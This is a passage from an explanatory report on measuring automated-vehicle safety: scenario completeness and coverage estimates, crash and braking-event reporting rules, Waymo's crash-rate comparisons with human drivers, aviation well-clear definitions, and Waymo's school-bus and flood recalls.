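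Celin's method assumes that the recordings contain no errors, but errors often look like rare types. If a radar registers a car in an empty cell, the resulting pattern may never occur again. If 40 of the 163 patterns seen only once were errors of this kind, the corrected missing mass would be 0.53 percent instead of 0.70, and Chao1 would give 98 unseen patterns instead of 173.

### How the number of clusters changes the answer

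Celin divided the road into cells by hand. A neural network can instead group recorded scenes by similarity, but someone still has to choose the number of groups, or clusters.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tested how this choice affects the amount of data needed. They used highD, a public collection of drone recordings from German motorways. Their network sorted 9,841 three-second scenes, each with up to nine vehicles, into 64, 128 or 256 clusters, though it used only 253 of the 256. The researchers then applied Hauer and colleagues' model with τ = 0.95.

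| Clusters | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| Formula | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

With p = 0.001, going from 64 to 253 clusters increased the required data ninefold. This is compatible with Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types does not matter, although Roßberg and colleagues say it contradicts that finding. Finer clustering produces some very rare clusters, and the simulation must run until it has sampled them, as in Hauer and colleagues' fourth distribution. A cluster containing only one of the 9,841 scenes would need about 29,500 samples, close to the result for 128 clusters. When p is 0.00001, the hypothetical type is again the rarest, and the number of clusters makes almost no difference.

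The 9,841 scenes are enough for only one of the nine cases, the one with 64 clusters and p = 0.001. A team could therefore call the same recordings complete or incomplete by changing the number of clusters.

Using few clusters saves data but can group dissimilar scenes together. With more clusters, the network reproduced the details of the scenes better but did not predict any better whether a car would change lanes. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that no reliable measure exists for choosing the right number of clusters.

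Their figures are also approximate. They limited the calculation to 100,000 simulations, and the standard deviation of some results is more than a quarter of the result. They had also balanced the data so that scenes with lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and no lane change were about equally common. This helps to train a network, but the cluster frequencies no longer match those on the motorway, which the coupon collector model requires.

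All these calculations assume that a scenario keeps its type. A follow-up study, *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026), tested this by adding one distant car to each of 50 scenes. The added car kept a constant speed, stayed in its lane and did not affect the car under study, so each scene should have remained in its cluster, but only 7 percent did.

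The researchers then trained the network to account for how the car under study changed its behaviour and how strongly each neighbour affected it. This greatly increased the share of scenes that stayed in their clusters despite an irrelevant car, but only to 57 percent. If the network groups scenes this inconsistently, a cluster that appears only once may be an accident of sorting.

Deciding where a scenario begins can also introduce errors. In the 2026 study, a new scenario starts when the car under study changes its behaviour, for example by braking after another car cuts in. People marked 119 such changes in the paths of 100 vehicles. The study's rules found 109 of them, along with 38 false ones, so about a quarter of the detected changes were false.

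### Two kinds of coverage and completeness

In the studies by Hauer and Roßberg, a collection is complete when it contains every type above a chosen frequency. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) separate four questions that can be confused when a collection is called complete.

| | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
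| Type I | Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD? | Do the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD? |
| Type II | Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the driving data? | Do the collected scenarios describe all relevant details in the driving data? |

If a test car's sensors fail to record a cyclist's path, the data lack type I completeness. If the path is in the data but the scenario description leaves it out, the description lacks type II completeness. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* and found no commonly agreed definition of completeness. They use "completeness" for the depth of a scenario's description and "coverage" for the breadth of a collection of scenarios.

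The 2024 paper measures only coverage. For type I, it uses tags such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane ahead", and checks whether each category of scenario has at least n examples with each tag:

coverage = (1 / (n × tags × categories)) × Σ min(n, examples)

The sum runs over every pair of tag and category. Because each pair counts for at most n, thousands of examples of one pair cannot make up for a shortage in another.

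De Gelder and his co-authors applied the formula to highD, with ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100 percent for n = 10, since even the scarcest of the 180 category-tag pairs had 12 examples. In that pair, the car under study changes lanes while another vehicle moves to the right. For n = 100, nine pairs had too few examples, and their counts reduce coverage to 96.6 percent.

For type II, the researchers calculated the share of recorded moments that belonged to at least one scenario. The ten categories covered about 75 percent. In the remaining moments, no vehicle was doing anything the categories described, or there was no other vehicle. Adding one category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, raised the figure to 100 percent.

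A quarter of the driving time fitted none of the ten categories, yet the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would be zero, because each category had at least 819 examples and so none occurred only once. The estimate works only if whoever sorts the data adds a new type for anything that does not fit. Hauer and colleagues mention the same problem with their real distribution, where no one could discover a seventh type because the six types were fixed.

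But categories can cover 100 percent of the time and still be too broad to be useful, as "driving on a motorway" and "driving on any other road" would be. De Gelder and his co-authors therefore also checked what share of the surrounding vehicles had a main part in at least one scenario. The categories covered every vehicle in the same lane up to 10 metres ahead. They missed some at 15 metres, because the second vehicle ahead can be that close in a traffic jam and none of the categories describes it. Coverage was much lower for vehicles in other lanes or behind.

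A false detection can raise these scores by covering a moment or a vehicle that no real scenario covers. The two types of coverage also conflict, because accounting for more of the data requires adding rare categories, which make it harder to collect enough examples with every tag. The paper leaves appropriate targets and any measure of completeness to future work.

### Repeated samples, a changing world and unvisited places

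The formulas treat each sample as a separate random draw, but recorded scenarios usually come in sequences with the same weather, road and traffic. In the 2024 highD study, each vehicle took a turn as the car under study, so the same pass could appear once as overtaking and once as being overtaken. Pal and colleagues' five-second sensor recordings started every 2.5 seconds, so most of each person's movements were counted twice.

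Repetition can make a large collection much less informative. Suppose a type makes up one in 10,000 scenarios but comes in bursts of ten, perhaps because it occurs only in hail. If a drive contains 100 scenarios, one drive in 1,000 has a burst. A developer with 46,000 scenarios has made only 460 drives, so the chance of having seen the type is 37 percent, compared with 99 percent if its occurrences were independent. The Good–Turing estimate would also be too low, because it relies on types seen exactly once and would miss a type that appears ten times in one hailstorm. Counting each type at most once per drive would reduce both errors but leave the developer with only 460 samples.

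The formulas also assume that the probabilities stay the same over time. If the 46,000 scenarios were spread evenly over two years and a new kind of delivery robot appeared in the last month, only about 1,900 of them could include it. If one in 10,000 scenarios that month involved the robot, the chance of having recorded one would be about 17 percent. The estimates cannot account for anything that first appears after the recording ends.

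Recorded driving also provides little information about places where nobody drove. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. If Celin's drivers had repeated their 46-kilometre route until every pattern had occurred many times, the missing mass would have fallen towards zero, even with no samples from snowy roads or after dark.

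For the same reason, a lack of new discoveries can mislead. De Gelder and colleagues' 2025 review describes a measure that tracks whether the number of distinct sequences of manoeuvres levels off as the data grow. The measure cannot give a percentage because nobody knows in advance at what number this should happen. The number may also level off because the drivers keep to the same roads.

The German reliability consultancy JHP applied a method from reliability engineering to the risk from undiscovered scenarios, according to *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), its report on its part in a research project. The report lists statistical tools for the whole project, including the Crow-AMSAA model, which tracks how the failure rate changes as testing continues. A falling rate of discovery would still need the same check on where and when the testing took place.

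Developers can partly address the problem by dividing the ODD into regions, seasons and times of day and applying the calculation to each part. Five regions, two seasons, and day and night would give 20 parts. Finding a type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios within a part, with 99 percent confidence, would take about 46,000 samples from that part, or 920,000 for the same confidence in each of the 20. The developer would also have to know which differences matter, because the calculation could still fail to account for a type that depends on something not used to divide the ODD, such as a local festival.

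## Counting events in service

Once an ADS is carrying passengers, developers and regulators count what goes wrong, including crashes, near-crashes, hard braking, blocked lanes and traffic violations. They have to decide what qualifies as an event, where one event ends and the next begins, who detects it, and what to divide the total by. Two fleets that drive equally well can have very different event rates if their operators make these choices differently.

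### Near-crashes and hard braking

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a small fleet is safe, so researchers also count near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies such as SHRP2, which record everyday driving. Virginia Tech's 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study (2006), one of the best known, defined a near-crash as a situation in which someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. A rapid manoeuvre was one that approached the limits of what the vehicle could do. As a guide, the researchers used braking harder than 0.5 g, or steering that accelerated the car sideways at more than 0.4 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²).

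Software first searched the recordings for possible events, and reviewers then watched the video to decide what had happened. The software flagged any braking at 0.6 g or more, for example, but flagged braking between 0.5 and 0.6 g only if the car was also within about four seconds of hitting something ahead. Reviewers could discard false alarms, but they could easily miss an event the software hadn't flagged, such as a pedestrian jumping clear of a car that never braked.

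In about two million miles of driving, the study found 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 "incidents", which needed a milder evasive response. The total is therefore 69, 830 or 9,125 events, depending on how severe an event must be to count. Including milder events lets a team calculate a rate sooner, but that rate helps estimate crash risk only if the milder events have similar causes to crashes.

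California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which sets the state's rules for testing automated vehicles, defines hard braking solely by numerical thresholds. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher, a company must report every time its automated driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² (about 0.51 g) for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 m/s.

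| Braking | Speed lost | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² for 0.6 s | 3.6 m/s (13 km/h) | Yes |
| 5.5 m/s² for 0.5 s | 2.75 m/s (10 km/h) | No, the loss of speed is too small |
| 4.9 m/s² for 2 s | 9.8 m/s (35 km/h) | No, the braking is too gentle |
| 7 m/s² for 0.4 s, twice, with a pause between | 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) | No, each burst is too short |

The second case might become reportable if the vehicle kept braking more gently, because the wording doesn't make clear whether speed lost during the gentler braking counts. The rule also doesn't define how to separate one event from the next. If an ADS brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.6 seconds, eases off for 0.2 seconds and then repeats the braking, a company could report one event or two. The company could merge bursts that are less than, for example, two seconds apart, but the total would then depend on that interval.

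Each report must include what the ADS identified as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" as one of the options. That should help the department find unnecessary stops. But an ADS that drove past a stopped school bus at a steady speed would record no braking event, so a low count can come from smooth driving or from missed hazards.

### What American authorities collect

The main national source is a standing order from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, which has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle also counts as involved if its driving contributed to a crash between others. For example, if a vehicle driven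 by an ADS brakes for no reason and causes two cars behind it to collide, it is involved in that crash even if nothing touched it.

The order applies if the ADS was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off just before the impact. The duty to report begins when the company receives information about the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not verified the facts.

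Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They report other ADS crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, an operator must report a crash that does $800 of damage if its robotaxi bumps a parked car, but not if another driver bumps the stationary robotaxi.

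Earlier versions of the order had no damage threshold, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not by itself mean that the vehicles had improved. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amended order for dropping some reports and for doing little about companies that report too few crashes.

In May 2026 NHTSA left the order unchanged. It declined requests to add near-misses and fleet mileage, mainly because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects that is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This is a reasonable defence, since one alarming report can justify an investigation without any mileage. But the country's only national collection of ADS crashes therefore cannot produce a crash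 rate unless a company volunteers its mileage.

California used to collect disengagement reports as well. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the old definition of a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies reported disengagements once a year, and many people ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. The ranking was a poor measure of safety because a company could improve its position by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

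California abolished disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must instead report system failures, immobilisations, braking events and miles driven. They also send the state the same crash reports they send NHTSA, and must continue to do so even if the federal order ends. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law.

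| Event | Definition | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Crash (federal and California) | Physical impact with actual or alleged damage, injury or death | Near-misses, violations without contact, and minor damage when another vehicle hits the ADS |
| System failure (California) | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably | Possibly bad decisions by an ADS with no fault |
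| Immobilisation (California) | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Long stops after which the vehicle continues by itself |
| Braking event (California) | More than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s, with a loss of at least 3 m/s | Failures to brake, and roads with limits below 35 mph |
| Notice of noncompliance (California) | A police officer observes an alleged traffic violation | Violations that no officer sees |

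The system failure category may leave out the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers, in which a vehicle behaves dangerously although nothing has broken. Suppose a test driver takes over because a fully working ADS is about to pass a stopped school bus. The definition requires a "malfunction", which suggests the company need not report the takeover. However, the definition also includes "degraded" performance, and the reporting categories include weather and the actions of other road users, so two companies could reasonably classify the same takeover differently.

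Immobilisations raise a similar problem. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and Waymo vehicles stopped in the road. The California State Assembly gives this as an example of immobilisation, but adds that the vehicles eventually completed their trips. The definition of immobilisation mentions only retrieval and human driving, so a vehicle that completed its trip without either would not meet it, however long it had blocked the lane. It is also unclear whether a vehicle meets the definition if a remote assistant gets it moving by sending it advice, because the reporting form has an option for a vehicle that moved on a remote assistant's command.

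Before the new rules, the department learned of these stops only from social media and the news. San Francisco officials believed they knew of only a fraction, since most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice. Company logs should contain many more, so the number of recorded stops could rise sharply even if the vehicles stopped no more often than before.

The rules also collect less about braking once a company moves from testing to a commercial service. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant for a deployment permit to submit its braking events from the previous 12 months. After that, according to the California State Assembly, only vehicles on testing permits have to report them. A fleet that brakes too often in commercial service would show up in this record only if it were also still testing. (The California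 Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxis, which, as Inside Global Tech notes, the new rules leave unchanged.)

### Miles, hours and encounters

Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles in a year and illegally passes a stopped school bus ten times. That is one violation per million miles, which sounds rare. But if the fleet met only 500 stopped school buses in that distance, it passed one in every 50. All of these numbers are invented. The two rates are related as follows:

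violations per mile = encounters per mile × violations per encounter

In the example, 0.00005 × 0.02 = 0.000001. The first factor depends on where and when the fleet drives, and the second on how well it handles school buses. If the company added ten million miles of night driving, when no school buses run, the rate per mile would halve while the rate per encounter stayed at one in 50.

A city still needs a rate per mile to estimate how many violations to expect, because that number depends on exposure as well as behaviour. An engineer checking whether the ADS can handle school buses needs the rate per encounter. For immobilised vehicles, the number of hours stopped may be a better measure than either rate, since one car that blocks a junction for two hours can do more harm than ten that each stop for a minute.

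Encounters are harder to count than miles because someone has to decide what counts as one. A bus on the far side of a divided road may not require the ADS to stop, and a bus that stops three times along one street could be one encounter or three. Including buses the ADS did not have to stop for would make the rate look better without any change in its driving.

The system being examined may also do the counting. Suppose the fleet's software fails to recognise five of the 500 buses and passes all five. If the company counts only the buses that the software recognised, it will find the other five violations in 495 encounters, or one in 99, when the true rate is one in 50. A separate detector or a human review of some recordings can find the missing buses, but a detector trained on the same data may miss the same ones.

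The unit in the numerator has to match too. If human drivers cover 50 million miles and have 100 crashes, each between two of their cars, they have two crashes per million miles but four crash involvements, because each crash counts once for each car. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so it has to compare its rate with the human involvement rate.

### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers'

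Waymo published its latest comparison with human drivers in September 2026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that over 271 million driverless miles (about 437 million kilometres), Waymo's vehicles were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives this reduction as 82 percent, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes.

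The company's previous update, which runs to March 2026 and covers 220.6 million miles, shows how it calculates these figures. Waymo counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human benchmark uses police crash records and mileage data from the same areas, and includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. The result is 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.91 for human drivers.

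The human benchmark includes a correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. This raises the benchmark by almost half. Without the correction, it would be about 2.66 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 73 percent, instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place and that the benchmark does not adjust for time of day.

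The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made an independent comparison using the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 736 crashes remained after its researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes without the automation engaged. The researchers estimated that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of these to the police. Many of the others were minor, and until the 2025 amendment even scraping the underside of the car while entering a parking lot counted as a crash.

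Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 crashes above this threshold in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. The threshold involved judgement. The researchers counted any crash in which an airbag inflated, for example, but left out those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. If a stricter reader had counted 96 Waymo crashes instead of 64, Waymo's rate would have been 53 percent lower than the human rate.

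Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small.

Both comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers in these cities, but much weaker evidence about any one kind of event. Waymo divides its injury crashes by type, and the table shows seven of these types for the period to March 2026.

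| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| Secondary crash | 46 | 19 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |

Waymo does better than the benchmark on every line, but by widely varying amounts. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 16 percent of the human total and nearly half of Waymo's. They include cases in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, so the table cannot show how many a smoother ADS would have avoided.

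Waymo could do much worse than the benchmark on a rare type of crash with almost no effect on its total. Suppose human drivers would have had two injury crashes of some type over this distance and Waymo had ten. If Waymo had also had two, its total would have been about 148 instead of 156, and its overall reduction 83 percent instead of 82.

These rates exclude events without a crash. Waymo's vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, but a violation counts in the comparison only if someone is hurt or an airbag inflates.

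Regulators therefore also investigate single events. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. Five days later NHTSA opened an investigation, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the vehicle had been cautious enough for that place and time. Investigators cannot judge this from a 93 percent reduction in pedestrian injuries, because that figure is an average over all streets and hours. To compare the vehicle with human drivers near schools, they would need to know how often each meets children there.

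### Numerical boundaries in aviation

Aviation has a more exact definition for one kind of event. American flight rules have long required pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, and pilots judge by eye what that means. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to make this judgement, so RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, put numbers to the term. Under its DO-365 standard for larger unmanned aircraft, two aircraft away from an airport lose well clear when all of the following are true:

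- Their heights differ by less than 450 feet (137 metres).
- On their present courses, they would pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) of each other horizontally.
- They are within 35 seconds of each other by a modified measure of time, or already within 4,000 feet horizontally.

The simplest measure of time is distance divided by closing speed. It fails when two aircraft fly almost side by side and drift together slowly, because they can be very close while the calculated time is still long. The standard therefore uses

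τ = (r² − D²) / (r × v)

Here r is the horizontal distance, v is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. The time τ reaches zero when the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally, rather than when they collide. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the same height and a combined 300 knots (556 km/h) lose well clear when they are about 5.7 kilometres apart. If one overtakes the other at a relative speed of 100 knots, they lose it at about 2.4 kilometres.

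Anyone with the two flight paths can calculate when the event began and ended, without knowing what either pilot intended. A second definition, the near mid-air collision, covers more dangerous cases, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Developers can also test against a defined population of encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built statistical models of American air traffic from radar recordings. The models use Bayesian networks, as Wiesbrock's railway model does, to generate realistic combinations of height, speed, turns and climbs for two aircraft about to meet. Developers simulate many of these encounters with and without the collision avoidance system. In an invented example, if 2,000 of 100,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 100 do with it, the system's risk ratio is 0.05. Because the ratio is calculated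 per encounter, adding flight hours with no other aircraft nearby does not lower it.

Road engineers cannot copy these distances directly. Two cars on a country road may pass within two metres of each other at a combined speed of 160 km/h, and neither driver regards this as an event. The cars are safe because each stays in its lane, so a definition for roads has to include lanes, right of way and what people are likely to do.

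Aviation's counts also depend partly on which standard is chosen. For small drones, a common standard sets the well-clear boundary at 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, with no time threshold, so the same two flight paths could count as a loss of well clear under one standard and not the other. The encounter models are also incomplete near the ground, where many small drones fly, because radar often misses aircraft there.

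## Recalls over hazards that were already known

A recall concerns a single defect, whereas a crash rate averages over many kinds of events. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must correct it and report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report. The report often includes an explanation of what went wrong. A robotaxi company usually corrects a defect by updating the software on its own cars.

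Waymo filed three such reports between December 2025 and July 2026, about school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction. These hazards were already known. Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 list includes floods and construction zones, and the competencies Waymo published in 2020 include work zones and school buses.

An ADS can fail in at least four ways when it meets a hazard. It may not recognise the hazard, may recognise it but respond wrongly, or may apply two rules that are each correct but conflict. The hazard may also be missing from the developer's list, which is the only one of these failures that a longer list helps prevent.

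### A stopped school bus and a rule about giving way

In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

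The cars also had a rule to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, while yielding to a school bus, the ADS sometimes determined that it was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved to get out of the way and illegally passed the school bus.

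Each rule makes sense by itself, and the rule about priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before the release. The conflict appeared when Waymo changed a third part of the software, the predictions. Tests of either rule alone could easily have missed it, and so could a list of road conditions, because a mistaken prediction that the bus driver wants to move is a state of the software. STPA might have been more useful, because analysts who use it consider what happens when a command ends too soon, in this case the command to stay stopped.

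Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November the company updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. It decided on a recall on 2 December, after its safety board reviewed information that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

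The change in predictions cannot explain every violation. Most of the fleet received the new release only in mid-September. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the Austin school district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, so at least seven are not among Waymo's 12 citations. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which suggests that some happened months before the release.

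Koopman asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either not known about it or not dealt with it. If it was new, Waymo's miles on earlier software were a poor guide to how its cars would behave around school buses. The dates suggest that both apply, because some violations happened before the August release and a new defect added to them.

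### The remote assistant's answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, about two months after the correction, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus picking up pupils. The bus faced the opposite direction on a five-lane road with no central divider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who can advise the ADS. Another car passed the bus before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, and none of the six hit anyone.

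This failure differs from the one in the recall because the ADS stopped and drove on only after a person gave it false information. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained why the assistant answered "No". It is also not known whether the ADS could have rejected an answer that contradicted its own camera data.

Koopman and Fratrik's list includes a remote operator who responds late, but not one who responds promptly with a wrong answer. Guidewords could have helped, because an analyst who applied Czarnecki's guideword "misleading" to the operator's answer would have arrived at roughly this event. The developer could then have required a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

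### Counts that do not match

Austin's school district, Atlanta's schools, Waymo and NHTSA have all published counts of the violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives 24 for Austin by mid-January 2026, while Education Week gives 23. For Atlanta, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives six rather than nine. NHTSA's latest filing has the lowest figure for Austin, eight citations from the district, according to a blog's summary, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

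| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the defect | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Violations recorded on video | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations recorded on video | August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 23 or 24 |
| Atlanta schools | Recorded violations | From May 2025 (for the higher figure) | 6 or 9 |
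| NHTSA | Citations from Austin | Not stated in the summary | 8 |

Some of the differences come from the definitions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, defines an incident to include passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm. NHTSA also tells Waymo to count multiple reports of the same incident separately, so a citation and a field report about one bus would add two to the total.

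The counts matter most for judging whether the fix worked. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reports the district's complaint that five violations came in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. But the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, and Waymo did not finish the update until the 17th, so the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software.

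Later violations are better evidence that the problem continued. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Austin recorded four or five violations between mid-November and mid-January. If holidays took up three of those weeks, that is a little under one per school week. The rate may have fallen, but there were too few violations to tell by how much.

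The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were travelling to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company told Shepardson that the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025).

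On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal and Bot Mutiny both report that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The published counts from Austin and Atlanta do not show this majority, so NHTSA probably has incidents from other places, from later months or from Waymo's own records. The agency treats the total number of incidents as confidential.

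The correction clearly did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, even though most came after it. The defect was widespread for only about two months before the correction, while almost a year passed between the correction and the query. For example, if the fleet had 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year, two thirds would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate had fallen by two thirds.

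Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is encouraging if it includes Austin, where every school bus has stop-arm cameras, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. It is weaker evidence for cities without such cameras, where a car can pass a bus without being cited. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

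Koopman writes that Waymo considered its cars better than human drivers even before the improvements, but his own rough calculation makes them perhaps ten times worse. According to NewsNation, Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations to all drivers between August and the time of its report, so Waymo's 19 violations would be about 0.3 percent of the total. If Waymo's cars also made up 0.3 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, they did about as well as everyone else, but if they made up only 0.03 percent, they did ten times worse. In its letter, NHTSA asks Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to make the comparison.

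### A flooded road

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo vehicle reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. As Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, but the water was impassable. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles because they all had the same defect and might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

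The hazard was on the list and the ADS detected it, so the fault was in the response. Waymo does not explain why the response depended on the speed of the road. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane risks a crash from behind, so a designer would want the ADS to be more certain before it stops there. If so, the failure also involved a conflict between stopping for water and not stopping in fast traffic. Another difficulty, implied by the word "potentially", is deciding how likely it must be that the water is too deep before the car stops.

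As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. In Koopman and Fratrik's terms, Waymo declared part of the hazard out of scope because the system did not yet handle it.

This makes the cars less likely to encounter water on the road but doesn't change how they respond to it. If a water main burst on a dry day, a weather restriction would not keep the cars away, and a car that reached the water might again slow down and drive on. Restricting the ODD is still a sensible temporary measure, because Waymo could do it within hours. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

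### Closed freeway lanes

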